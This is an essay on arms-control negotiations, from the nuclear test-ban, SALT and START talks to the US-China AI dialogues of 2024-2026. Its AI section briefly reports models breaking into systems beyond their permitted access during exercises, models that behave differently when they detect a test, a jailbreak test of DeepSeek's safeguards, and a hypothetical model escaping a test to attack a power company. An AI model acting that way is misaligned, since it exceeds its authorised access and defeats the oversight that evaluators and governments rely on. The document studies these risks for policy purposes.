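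A trusted third party could supply the missing judgement. Akerlof notes that certifiers have to be credible and that such institutions can acquire harmful power. If leaders think there is an even chance that an outside body secretly works for the rival, a body that catches half of all traps is worth no more to them than experts of their own who catch a quarter. The superpowers were unlikely to find a third party that both would trust with their secrets, and only the two of them sat on the commission that oversaw the ABM Treaty.

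Reversible steps limit the damage from a mistake. If the government can leave as soon as it discovers a trap, and so loses 3 instead of 8, it can accept an agreement that has at least a 3/7 chance, or about 43 per cent, of being fair. At 0.6, it can sign without any experts. The rival can leave too, which may make a fair agreement less valuable, but even if its value falls from 4 to 3, the threshold rises only to one-half. The government still needs someone who will recognise the trap in time to get out.

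Negotiators used temporary terms more than once. *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that the 1972 limits on offensive weapons were a five-year freeze, while the ABM Treaty had no end date. After the failed Moscow meeting of March 1977, two American officials, Leslie Gelb and William Hyland, proposed a three-part package to restart SALT II. The first part would contain what the two sides had agreed at Vladivostok, the second would put the harder questions into a protocol that would soon expire, and the third would set out principles for later cuts. Gelb told the Musgrove conference that both sides could live with answers to the hard questions if they applied only for a short time.

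A government is no longer bound by its promises once an agreement's time limit runs out, but the expiry doesn't undo what the other side has built in the meantime. Both countries had put MIRVs on their missiles by the time the five-year freeze was due to run out in 1977.

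## What other treaties show about comparable expertise

The United States and the Soviet Union reached two SALT agreements although their negotiators knew very different things, so comparable expertise can't be strictly necessary. We can't tell from SALT whether an agreement would be a good one if both sides had good experts, because the Soviet civilians never had enough access to the facts. Negotiations on nuclear testing, biological weapons and strategic arms reductions offer better evidence.

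### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower would not discuss a ban on nuclear tests until scientists had agreed on how to detect violations. Nikita Khrushchev at first called this a delaying tactic but gave way in May 1958, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. Experts met in Geneva that July. The Americans, British, French and Canadians formed one team, facing delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania.

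The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that American officials wanted a chairman who was not one of the "extremists" on a test ban. They chose the physicist James Fisk, whom both camps could accept, and gave him one colleague who opposed a ban and one who mildly favoured it. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included two celebrated scientists, Nikolai Semenov and Igor Tamm.

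Herbert Scoville, a CIA official who took part, thought the Soviet team was weak. After three weeks, he wrote to a colleague that only Fedorov and Semenov could speak competently about detection, and that Tamm knew nothing about it (Scoville, 1958, *Extract of a Letter from Dr. Scoville to Mr. Andry*). Better-qualified people sat in the back rows. Scoville may have been flattering his own side, but he acknowledged that the Soviets had their own data and a real scientific case on earthquakes and underground explosions.

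The Soviets usually argued from simple theories and the Americans from test records. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville says the Soviets calculated how far away instruments could detect the pressure wave from an explosion in the air. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the distances were much shorter than the Soviets had calculated. The Soviets accepted the Western text almost unchanged. They did better on radio signals. An American cited a test whose radio pulse had been shielded, then had to admit that the explosion was 75 feet underground, which the Soviets enjoyed.

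Underground tests were the hardest to detect. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, while an earthquake pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others. The experts agreed that telling the two apart therefore required clear recordings of the first movement from at least five stations. The West calculated that doing this for explosions as small as one kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide, whereas the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested designing the network for five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 land stations by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria.

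Just before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted the Western figure. Between 15 and 20 of the stations would be on Soviet territory, each with 30 or more staff. The Soviets also accepted occasional flights over national territory with foreign observers on board, and on-site inspections of suspicious events, of which Scoville expected 20 to 100 a year. In his telegram to Washington, *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva*, Villard inferred that Moscow had revised Fedorov's instructions during the talks.

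The less well-prepared side had accepted the other's figures because its government wanted an agreement and the other side had measurements. But the experts could not agree on who would run the network. Villard reported in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva* that Fedorov wanted "parity" in the network's governing body and that Fisk refused to discuss the matter.

### New data and the partial ban of 1963

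The experts on both sides knew less than their report suggested. They had based their conclusions about underground tests on a single American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. In October 1958, just before a moratorium on testing began, the United States carried out several more, and five produced useful seismic records. The first movement of the ground was a less reliable way to tell explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and about twice as many earthquakes as expected resembled an explosion of a given size. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) notes that the threshold for reliable detection rose from about 5 kilotons to about 20.

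Fisk thought the new data considerably more reliable than the old, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. On 5 January 1959 the American delegation gave the Soviets the data without proposing what to do about it. The next day, according to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, a panel in Washington began looking for ways to improve the network without adding manned stations. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) gives three reasons for the haste: Eisenhower wanted to tell the truth, opponents of a ban could have leaked the data, and the American agencies would probably not have agreed on a reasonable proposal. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, called the data an excuse to send in ten times as many inspection teams.

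In November 1959 the Soviets finally sent seismologists to discuss the new data. The two sides were now much better matched, but they disagreed about almost everything, including whether the American seismograph distorted signals and which stations' readings to trust. Yurii Riznichenko threw out readings taken between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosions because he considered them unreliable, while the Americans used them all.

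These choices produced two formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of an underground explosion with a yield of *Y* kilotons. The American formula was *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviet one was *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*.

| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |
| 45 kilotons | 5.30 | 5.30 |

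The formulas agree for large explosions but diverge for small ones, the ones a cheat would try to hide. At one kiloton, the Soviet formula implies a signal about three and a half times as strong as the American one does. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changed the monitoring problem. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets estimated 3,000.

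Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. For example, the Americans Hans Bethe and Albert Latter disagreed about a test ban, which Bethe supported and Latter opposed, but both argued that a country could muffle an explosion in a large cavern. McDonnell writes that the Soviet scientists had instructions to ignore or dispute inconvenient evidence. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found no sign that they disbelieved their own arguments. McDonnell and Barth may both be right, since scientists can sincerely hold the view their government wants, and such instructions would not have appeared in the records.

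Better-matched experts had not made agreement easier. In 1958 the Soviets had little data to dispute Western figures, but in 1959 they could find fault with each one. The governments' aims had also changed. By February 1959 American officials doubted that Moscow would sign an acceptable treaty and were increasingly concerned to avoid blame for failure. Eisenhower had even expected the Soviets to refuse the technical talks.

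More research helped, though slowly. The Pentagon increased funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and by the summer of 1962 American scientists had found that they had overestimated the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union. There were about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100, and about 170 above magnitude 4, rather than 600. The old estimates came from records from 1932 and 1936. Seismographs in deep holes also proved five to ten times as sensitive as those at the surface. The Soviets had been right that detection would get easier, although a test in loose soil produced a signal only a fourteenth as strong as one in granite. Jacobson and Stein judged that the United States began to have adequate technical information for its negotiating position only in 1962.

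The United States then offered to reduce the number of inspections and let each country's own staff run its stations. But it still insisted that some inspections be obligatory, and the Soviet Union refused. On 27 August 1962 the Americans and British proposed a partial ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This ban needed no stations or inspectors on Soviet soil. The three governments signed such a treaty in August 1963.

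The dispute over seismology explains why the treaty left out underground tests, but not why it came in 1963. The United States offered to ban only atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Khrushchev rejected the idea as deceptive. Between then and 1963, the politics changed much more than the experts' ability to detect a test in the air. Barth credits the Cuban missile crisis with changing both governments' minds. Cameron adds that a ban on atmospheric tests would make it harder for West Germany to build a bomb, which mattered greatly to Moscow, and that the two powers informally linked this to the security of West Berlin.

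### The Biological Weapons Convention

The test ban talks got stuck on verification, but the governments that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention largely did without it. Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so the United States was asking others to give up weapons it had already decided it did not need. The convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it set up no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

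Soviet scientists knew a great deal about biological weapons. The army had worked on them since the 1920s and had several laboratories for this work. Soviet biologists were weaker in genetics, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had suppressed the field, and it did not recover until the mid-1960s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist in the Academy of Sciences, promoted the use of molecular biology in weapons, which was also a way to get money for a science that had fallen badly behind.

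Within about two years of signing the convention, the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that made medicines and secretly developed biological weapons. By the 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Their work included antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax. Former participants have said they assumed the Americans had a secret programme too.

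Foreign experts had little chance of proving any of this from outside. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. To tell which it is doing, a biologist has to enter the building, take samples and talk to the staff.

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation to scientists in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for the American renunciation of biological weapons, found it plausible. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk, where they interviewed victims' families and worked out where the victims had been in early April.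 Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Meselson's team found this evidence because they had access to the families, not because he had become more expert since 1988.

By then the programme was mostly known. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, had defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged the programme in 1992. Inspectors might have missed a small laboratory, but they would have had a better chance of finding an organisation as large as Biopreparat. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the negotiations failed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

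The scientists who knew most about the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons program depended on it for their careers, and probably few Soviet diplomats knew about it. More biologists on either delegation would not have made the Biological Weapons Convention safer unless they could also inspect the laboratories.

### START I and the meaning of stability

By the time the two governments signed START I in July 1991, the Soviet side had officers and civilians who could argue about counting rules in detail. Both governments endorsed "strategic stability" in the preamble, which many historians take as evidence that they had finally agreed on what it required. In *Negotiating Primacy* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025), James Cameron argues that they had not, and that Washington's version prevailed because the United States could hold out longer.

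Thomas Schelling's idea of stability applied to both countries' weapons, but from the mid-1970s American officials used it mainly to argue against large Soviet land-based missiles with many warheads. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24 per cent on land and half on submarines, so a special limit on land-based missiles would mostly affect the Soviet Union.

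The Soviet version was closer to Schelling's. Moscow wanted to limit missile defences in space and accurate new American weapons, including low-flying cruise missiles. The table follows Cameron's comparison of the 1985 positions with the treaty.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits as a condition of cuts | No new limits |
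| Heavy land-based missiles | Special limits | No special limits | Cut by half, from 308 to 154 |
| Cruise missiles launched at sea | No limits | Ban those with ranges over 600 km | Separate pledge of no more than 880 nuclear ones, without verification |
| Cruise missiles launched from aircraft | Allow | Ban those with ranges over 600 km | Allowed, under generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with limits on warheads and movement |

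Cameron counts three American wins, one compromise that favoured the United States and one Soviet win, on mobile missiles.

The counting rules for bombers gave the United States a large advantage, although they looked fairly equal. An American B-52 could carry 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles but counted as carrying 10, so 150 aircraft could carry 3,000 missiles and count as 1,500. A Soviet bomber could carry 16 but counted as carrying 8, so 180 aircraft could carry 2,880 and count as 1,440. But Soviet analysts expected their country to deploy only about 1,600 such missiles. Largely for this reason, they estimated that under the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union 7,380.

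Soviet analysts had worked out what the rules would do, so ignorance does not explain the outcome. In an internal analysis, Soviet experts had warned that the American limits on particular types of missile would wreck the structure of the Soviet force and leave the American one alone. Mikhail Gorbachev later complained to the American secretary of state that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". The Soviet leaders knew from their experts what they were giving up, but this knowledge did not give them anything to bargain with.

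Economic weakness accounts for much of this, but it explains the concessions of 1989 and 1991 better than the earlier ones. Gorbachev agreed to halve the heavy missiles in October 1986, and in December 1987 he accepted a ceiling on ballistic missile warheads close to the American figure. The Soviet economy was already in difficulty then, but it did not begin to unravel until the end of the decade. In September 1989 Moscow stopped making a treaty depend on limits in space, and agreed to leave sea-launched cruise missiles out of the main limits. In the summer of 1991 Gorbachev hurried to settle the last issues before the G7 summit, where he hoped to get aid.

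The earlier Soviet concessions owe more to Gorbachev's beliefs. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that no enemy would attack a country that could retaliate, and that if the Soviet Union started matching the Americans rifle for rifle, it could forget about building socialism. He also expected large Soviet concessions to pressure Ronald Reagan to make some of his own, but he was mostly wrong.

Some Soviet experts wanted these concessions too. Specialists in the Foreign Ministry thought the big missiles in silos were too vulnerable and preferred a force with more mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. The Soviet air force supported generous counting rules for cruise missiles because it hoped to get more of them. It turned against START I in late 1991, when it became clear that there would be no money for them.

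Cameron makes a strong case that the treaty favoured the United States, but counting wins against opening positions exaggerates how much, because governments often open with demands they don't expect to get. The United States planned to build mobile missiles itself, so dropping its demand to ban them was a small concession. Soviet scientists had concluded that cheap countermeasures could defeat a space-based defence, which made it easier to give up on limiting one. Two months after signing, the United States withdrew its sea-based nuclear cruise missiles from day-to-day service anyway.

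An advantage for one side doesn't necessarily make a treaty dangerous. Cameron accepts that cutting the heavy missiles was, by itself, consistent with Schelling's theory, because they were both threatening and easy to destroy. He objects that START I placed only light restrictions on accurate American submarine missiles and cruise missiles. The treaty probably reduced one reason to strike first and left others in place. Both governments understood what they were signing, which was less true of SALT I.

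### Comparing the cases

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much the two sides' negotiators and advisers differed in knowledge or ability. The table includes the failed technical talks of 1959 because successful negotiations alone would give a misleading picture.

| Case | Facts about weapons | Strategic theory | Verification | Negotiation | Agreement? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
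| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Medium | Little bearing | Large, West ahead | Small | Yes, on a technical report | Less than five months |
| Technical talks, 1959 | Small | Little bearing | Small | Small | No | – |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Small | Medium, US ahead | Small for the tests it banned | Small | Yes | Yes, still in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Large, because the Soviet programme was secret | Little bearing | Small, as neither side had good methods | Small | Yes | Still in force, but the Soviet Union violated it for some twenty years |
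| SALT I, 1972 | Large for Soviet civilians, small for officers | Large, US ahead | Medium | Medium, Soviets ahead in continuity | Yes | ABM Treaty for 30 years; limits on launchers for a planned five |
| SALT II, 1979 | Medium | Medium, US ahead | Small | Medium, Soviets ahead in continuity | Yes | Never in force, though both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
| START I, 1991 | Small | Small | Small | Small | Yes | Yes, until it expired in 2009 |

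SALT I shows that agreement doesn't require comparable experts on both sides. The 1959 talks show that comparable experts aren't enough to produce agreement, and START I shows that they don't guarantee an even bargain. It is much harder to say how much expertise improves the odds of agreement. The gaps in expertise were smallest in 1991, when the treaty was also the most detailed, but by then the Soviet Union had a leader who badly wanted agreements.

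Other conditions may matter more than comparable expertise. McDonnell compared three early attempts at nuclear cooperation, including the test moratorium. He concluded that cooperation lasts when neither side expects to gain an edge over the other, leaders think long term and cheating is hard to hide. Experts can help make cheating harder to hide, as seismologists eventually did, but they have much less influence over the other two conditions.

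Anyone who rates these gaps today knows how each negotiation ended, and may unconsciously see a larger gap where the talks went badly. The same two governments dominated all seven negotiations, and their officials carried lessons from one to the next, so the table is closer to one long case than to seven separate ones.

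## Expertise on both sides of talks about AI

Unlike the US-Soviet nuclear talks, the talks on AI are between the United States and China and concern a technology that private companies build. They are still at an early stage. The two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue and to warn each other about serious incidents, but have not agreed to any limits. For now, each side needs expertise mainly to understand the other's proposals and warnings, so people with that expertise have to be in the talks.

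### The delegations in Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments' experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. They met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists the agencies on both sides, and Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account gives essentially the same list.

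| Role | American delegation | Chinese delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tarun Chhabra, White House director for technology and national security; Seth Center, State Department envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania |
| Leader's or Party's foreign policy staff | National Security Council | Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
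| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Science, industry and regulation | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator |
| Defence ministry | None listed | None listed |
| AI companies | None listed | None listed |

The public record doesn't show which side had more technical knowledge at the talks. The heads of the American delegation, Chhabra and Center, worked on technology, while Yang, who led the Chinese delegation, worked on relations with a region. But China sent officials from four bodies that deal with science, industry or the internet, which is more than the United States did. Some staff of the American AI Safety Institute may have attended, since it belonged to the Commerce Department. Neither government named anyone below the heads of delegation, and a science ministry could have sent an engineer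 or an administrator.

The two governments also wanted to discuss different things. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), the Chinese side tried to reverse American limits on technology exports and proposed joint research projects. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The meeting produced no joint statement, and more technical expertise would probably not have settled the disagreement over export controls.

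That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, but the decision it covered was clear.

### The dialogue and incident channel of 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks about AI. A month earlier, the American company Anthropic had released Mythos, a model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried officials in both countries. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that two months after the summit, the governments had announced few details.

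Officials who were already negotiating about trade also took on AI. On 20 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for economic talks that also covered AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). An American official told Curi and Caputo (*Scoop*, 2026) that Bessent and Greer were chosen because they were the "point guys on China". Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

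China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Treasury, the Trade Representative's office and the Chinese Commerce Ministry now had leading roles, but none of them appears in the Geneva lists. When the American SALT team lost most of its members in 1973, the Soviet delegates stayed. This time both countries changed the institutions in charge, so what the Geneva delegates learned about each other may not have reached their successors.

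The governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The last row of the table adds topics each side expected to raise in November. The American topics come from Bessent, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese topics come from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What China and the US will discuss in the November AI dialogue") by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state television, and are not an official agenda.

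| Item | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Possible topics | Checks on advanced systems before release, human authority over consequential decisions, incident alerts | Grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, a part for more countries |

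"Super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it. Researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people, so an official who took it literally might wonder whether the channel covers today's models. Both governments presumably know what they mean, but they have started with different names for the subject, much as the SALT delegations did with Soviet missiles.

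The larger gaps are in how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what a notification would contain. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue take place?").

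A recent incident shows why the threshold is hard to set. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that anyone had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, it is unclear whether Washington should have alerted Beijing, because the known harm was small but a model had entered a foreign government's system during a company's own exercise. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two sides to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which events to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.

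Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These rules differ, since a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles might break the first but satisfy the second. It is also unclear whether "involved" means choosing a target, approving one or being able to cancel the attack. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed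 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

The governments had not announced a date for the November exchange by the 17th, and neither seems to have announced a separate session since. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who knows what about AI

Companies hold most of the facts about AI, much as the General Staff held the facts about weapons in the Soviet Union. They know what their unreleased models can do, how they trained them and what went wrong in testing. A government can demand some of this information, but its officials have to know what to ask for. Outsiders have less access to it. *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese AI companies declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress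 in the summer of 2026. The advisers had arrived just as the United States was accusing one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of improperly using Anthropic's models.

American experts can now learn a good deal from what their Chinese rivals publish, as Soviet experts did from American publications during SALT. Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which means that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it on their own computers. Those weights don't show what a company is training next. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell access to closed models, which outsiders can use but not inspect.

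In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The American government wanted American models to win, but others could download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

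Chinese researchers do similar work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested recent models for dangers such as deception, the ability to copy themselves, and help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Models have improved much since then, so neither set of results describes today's systems. But both countries evidently have people who can design such tests and could read each other's methods.

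The gap in building models also looks small. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from early October 2026 that the best Chinese models scored about 3 per cent below their American rivals on benchmarks, compared with 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Benchmarks measure released models, and a company may have a much better one that it has not released. China is further behind in hardware, and Bessent thought its chip industry was probably many years behind. But Chinese engineers build AI models themselves, so a shortage of chips does not stop them from understanding an American proposal about those models.

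Both countries also lack a settled strategic theory for AI. By 1969 American strategists could explain why a particular limit might make a first strike more or less tempting. No one can yet explain the effects of limits on AI with comparable confidence. Experts have no agreed equivalent of counting the missiles that would survive an attack, and they disagree about which dangers matter most. When asked whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said, "The short answer is no." He cited the two countries' different perceptions of risk and the lack of data for such negotiations.

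Americans disagree about how to govern AI, so even if China wanted to learn an American theory, it would have to choose which one. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council in September for shared rules. A day later, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A few hours after that, Xi stood beside him and spoke of the two countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control. Americans also disagreed about missile defence in the 1960s, but their government had chosen one side's theory as its basis for negotiating.

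Verifying an agreement on AI is harder than verifying one on missile silos was, and closer to the problem of biological weapons. A model is a set of files that someone can copy, and a system that finds software flaws for a bank can also find them for an attacker. Inspectors with full access may still be misled. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries exchange methods for testing models that behave differently when they detect a test. He also wondered how to build sandboxes, the sealed environments for running a model safely, that could contain these models. Neither country has solved these problems, so neither would be lecturing the other.

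Negotiating skill may be the smallest difficulty, since He and Bessent's teams had reached their eighth round of economic talks by September. Trade negotiators are used to package deals, and one here could include chips. Looser American controls on chip exports were among Xi's main requests in Washington, but three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Combining chips and safety in one package gives each side something to trade, but tariff specialists may then decide what a safety promise is worth.

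### Unofficial dialogues and safety institutes

Scientists began talking before the governments did. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in England in October 2023, have brought together senior Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI systems. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone build weapons of mass destruction.

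Another series of unofficial meetings, between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, has discussed AI in national security since 2019. It has produced a glossary of AI terms, which is useful because the two governments can't agree on what to call the technology. A 2024 article in China-US Focus predicted that such meetings would remain the most productive talks on military AI. It singled out exercises in which participants had simulated a conflict involving AI.

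The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, summarises the scientific evidence on risks and makes no policy recommendations. About 30 governments, including those of the United States and China, nominated people to its advisory panel. A Chinese official who distrusts American companies can therefore read about the same evidence in a document that Chinese experts helped review.

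Several countries have set up government institutes to test advanced AI models, but at first it was unclear which Chinese organization they should deal with. In February 2025, a group of existing Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart. Its members have expertise, but a foreign institute may still have to find out which of them speaks for the government.

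In July 2026 China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Chinese experts may end up working more closely with experts from those countries than with Americans.

There is little evidence that any of this has changed policy. Roytburg observed that Bessent's notification scheme resembled one that Amodei had urged on the Security Council, but the speech cannot have been the source, because Bessent met He on 20 September and Amodei spoke on the 23rd. Anthropic may have made the same case in private. Xi's words about human control echoed what Bengio and others had told the council a day earlier, but a committee under China's science ministry had already written in its September 2021 ethical norms that AI should always remain under human control.

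The best sign of influence is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, whose writers had spoken to leading participants in unofficial dialogues and to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. Their list of topics refers to models that escape or get out of control, as safety researchers in both countries do, so the ideas have at least reached people close to the talks. They may have come from the dialogues, from the Shanghai laboratory's own research or from the news, since by then OpenAI's models had also hacked an American company, Hugging Face. Historians had the same trouble tracing ideas to the Pugwash meetings, even with archives and thirty years of hindsight.

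### The case for preparing experts before a crisis

In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, drew on Adler's account of expert communities. He took three lessons from nuclear weapons. First, norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them. Second, organised communities of experts can do much to bring about arms control. Third, many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents that arise from the ordinary working of complicated systems, so a promise of human control is a largely inadequate safeguard.

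The last of these is directly relevant to the understanding in Shenzhen. If a human approves a strike on the advice of a faulty system, a human has been involved, but the strike is still a mistake. To write a better rule, negotiators would need to know how such systems fail, which is the kind of thing Maas's community of experts could tell them.

Maas's argument supports organising experts, but it does not by itself show that both sides need equally good ones. Adler's community was at first purely American. The case for preparing people on both sides in advance depends on timing. The SALT delegations were already meeting regularly and still needed three weeks to clear up their misunderstanding about launch on warning, whereas an AI incident could require a decision within hours.

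Suppose an American company's model gets out of a test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Washington warns Beijing that this is an accident. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers that looks like an attack, and an attacker would also call it an accident. They need someone who knows to ask which model it is, what access it had, whether copies are running elsewhere, and what its activity logs should look like if the story is true. If nobody there can judge the answers, the cautious course is to assume the worst. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a government might mistake a technical event for an attack because the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

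The experts in Beijing would not need to match those at the American company. They would need to be good enough to make it reasonable to believe a true warning, just as the suspicious government only had to catch enough traps. It would help if they had already met the people sending the warning. China-US Focus expressed doubt in 2024 that an AI hotline would be very useful, because earlier crisis channels between the two countries had worked badly. This is a reason to prepare the people as well as the hotline. The governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but the military and AI channels could easily end up with different staff.

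Having experts on both sides also makes warnings more credible. When American companies called for slower AI development in September, China's Foreign Ministry cautioned against "fear-mongering". To Beijing, a proposal by the leading companies to slow down can look like a way to keep their lead. Chinese researchers who had tested comparable models could tell their government whether the danger was real, and the government would have less reason to suspect their motives.

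Some former American officials make a more self-interested case. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, said that talks let the United States see where China is going with AI, including its failures. She added that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade sceptical senators, but Chinese officials who read it will tell their country's engineers to say as little as possible.

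### Objections to helping the other side's experts

One worry is that safety research also makes AI more capable. If American researchers explain how a model escaped a sandbox, Chinese engineers can build a better sandbox, but they also learn of a weakness that others may not have fixed. A test for dangerous hacking skills can also be used to train a model to hack. The seismologists who went to Kazakhstan in 1986 faced less of this risk, because their seismometers could not help anyone build a better bomb.

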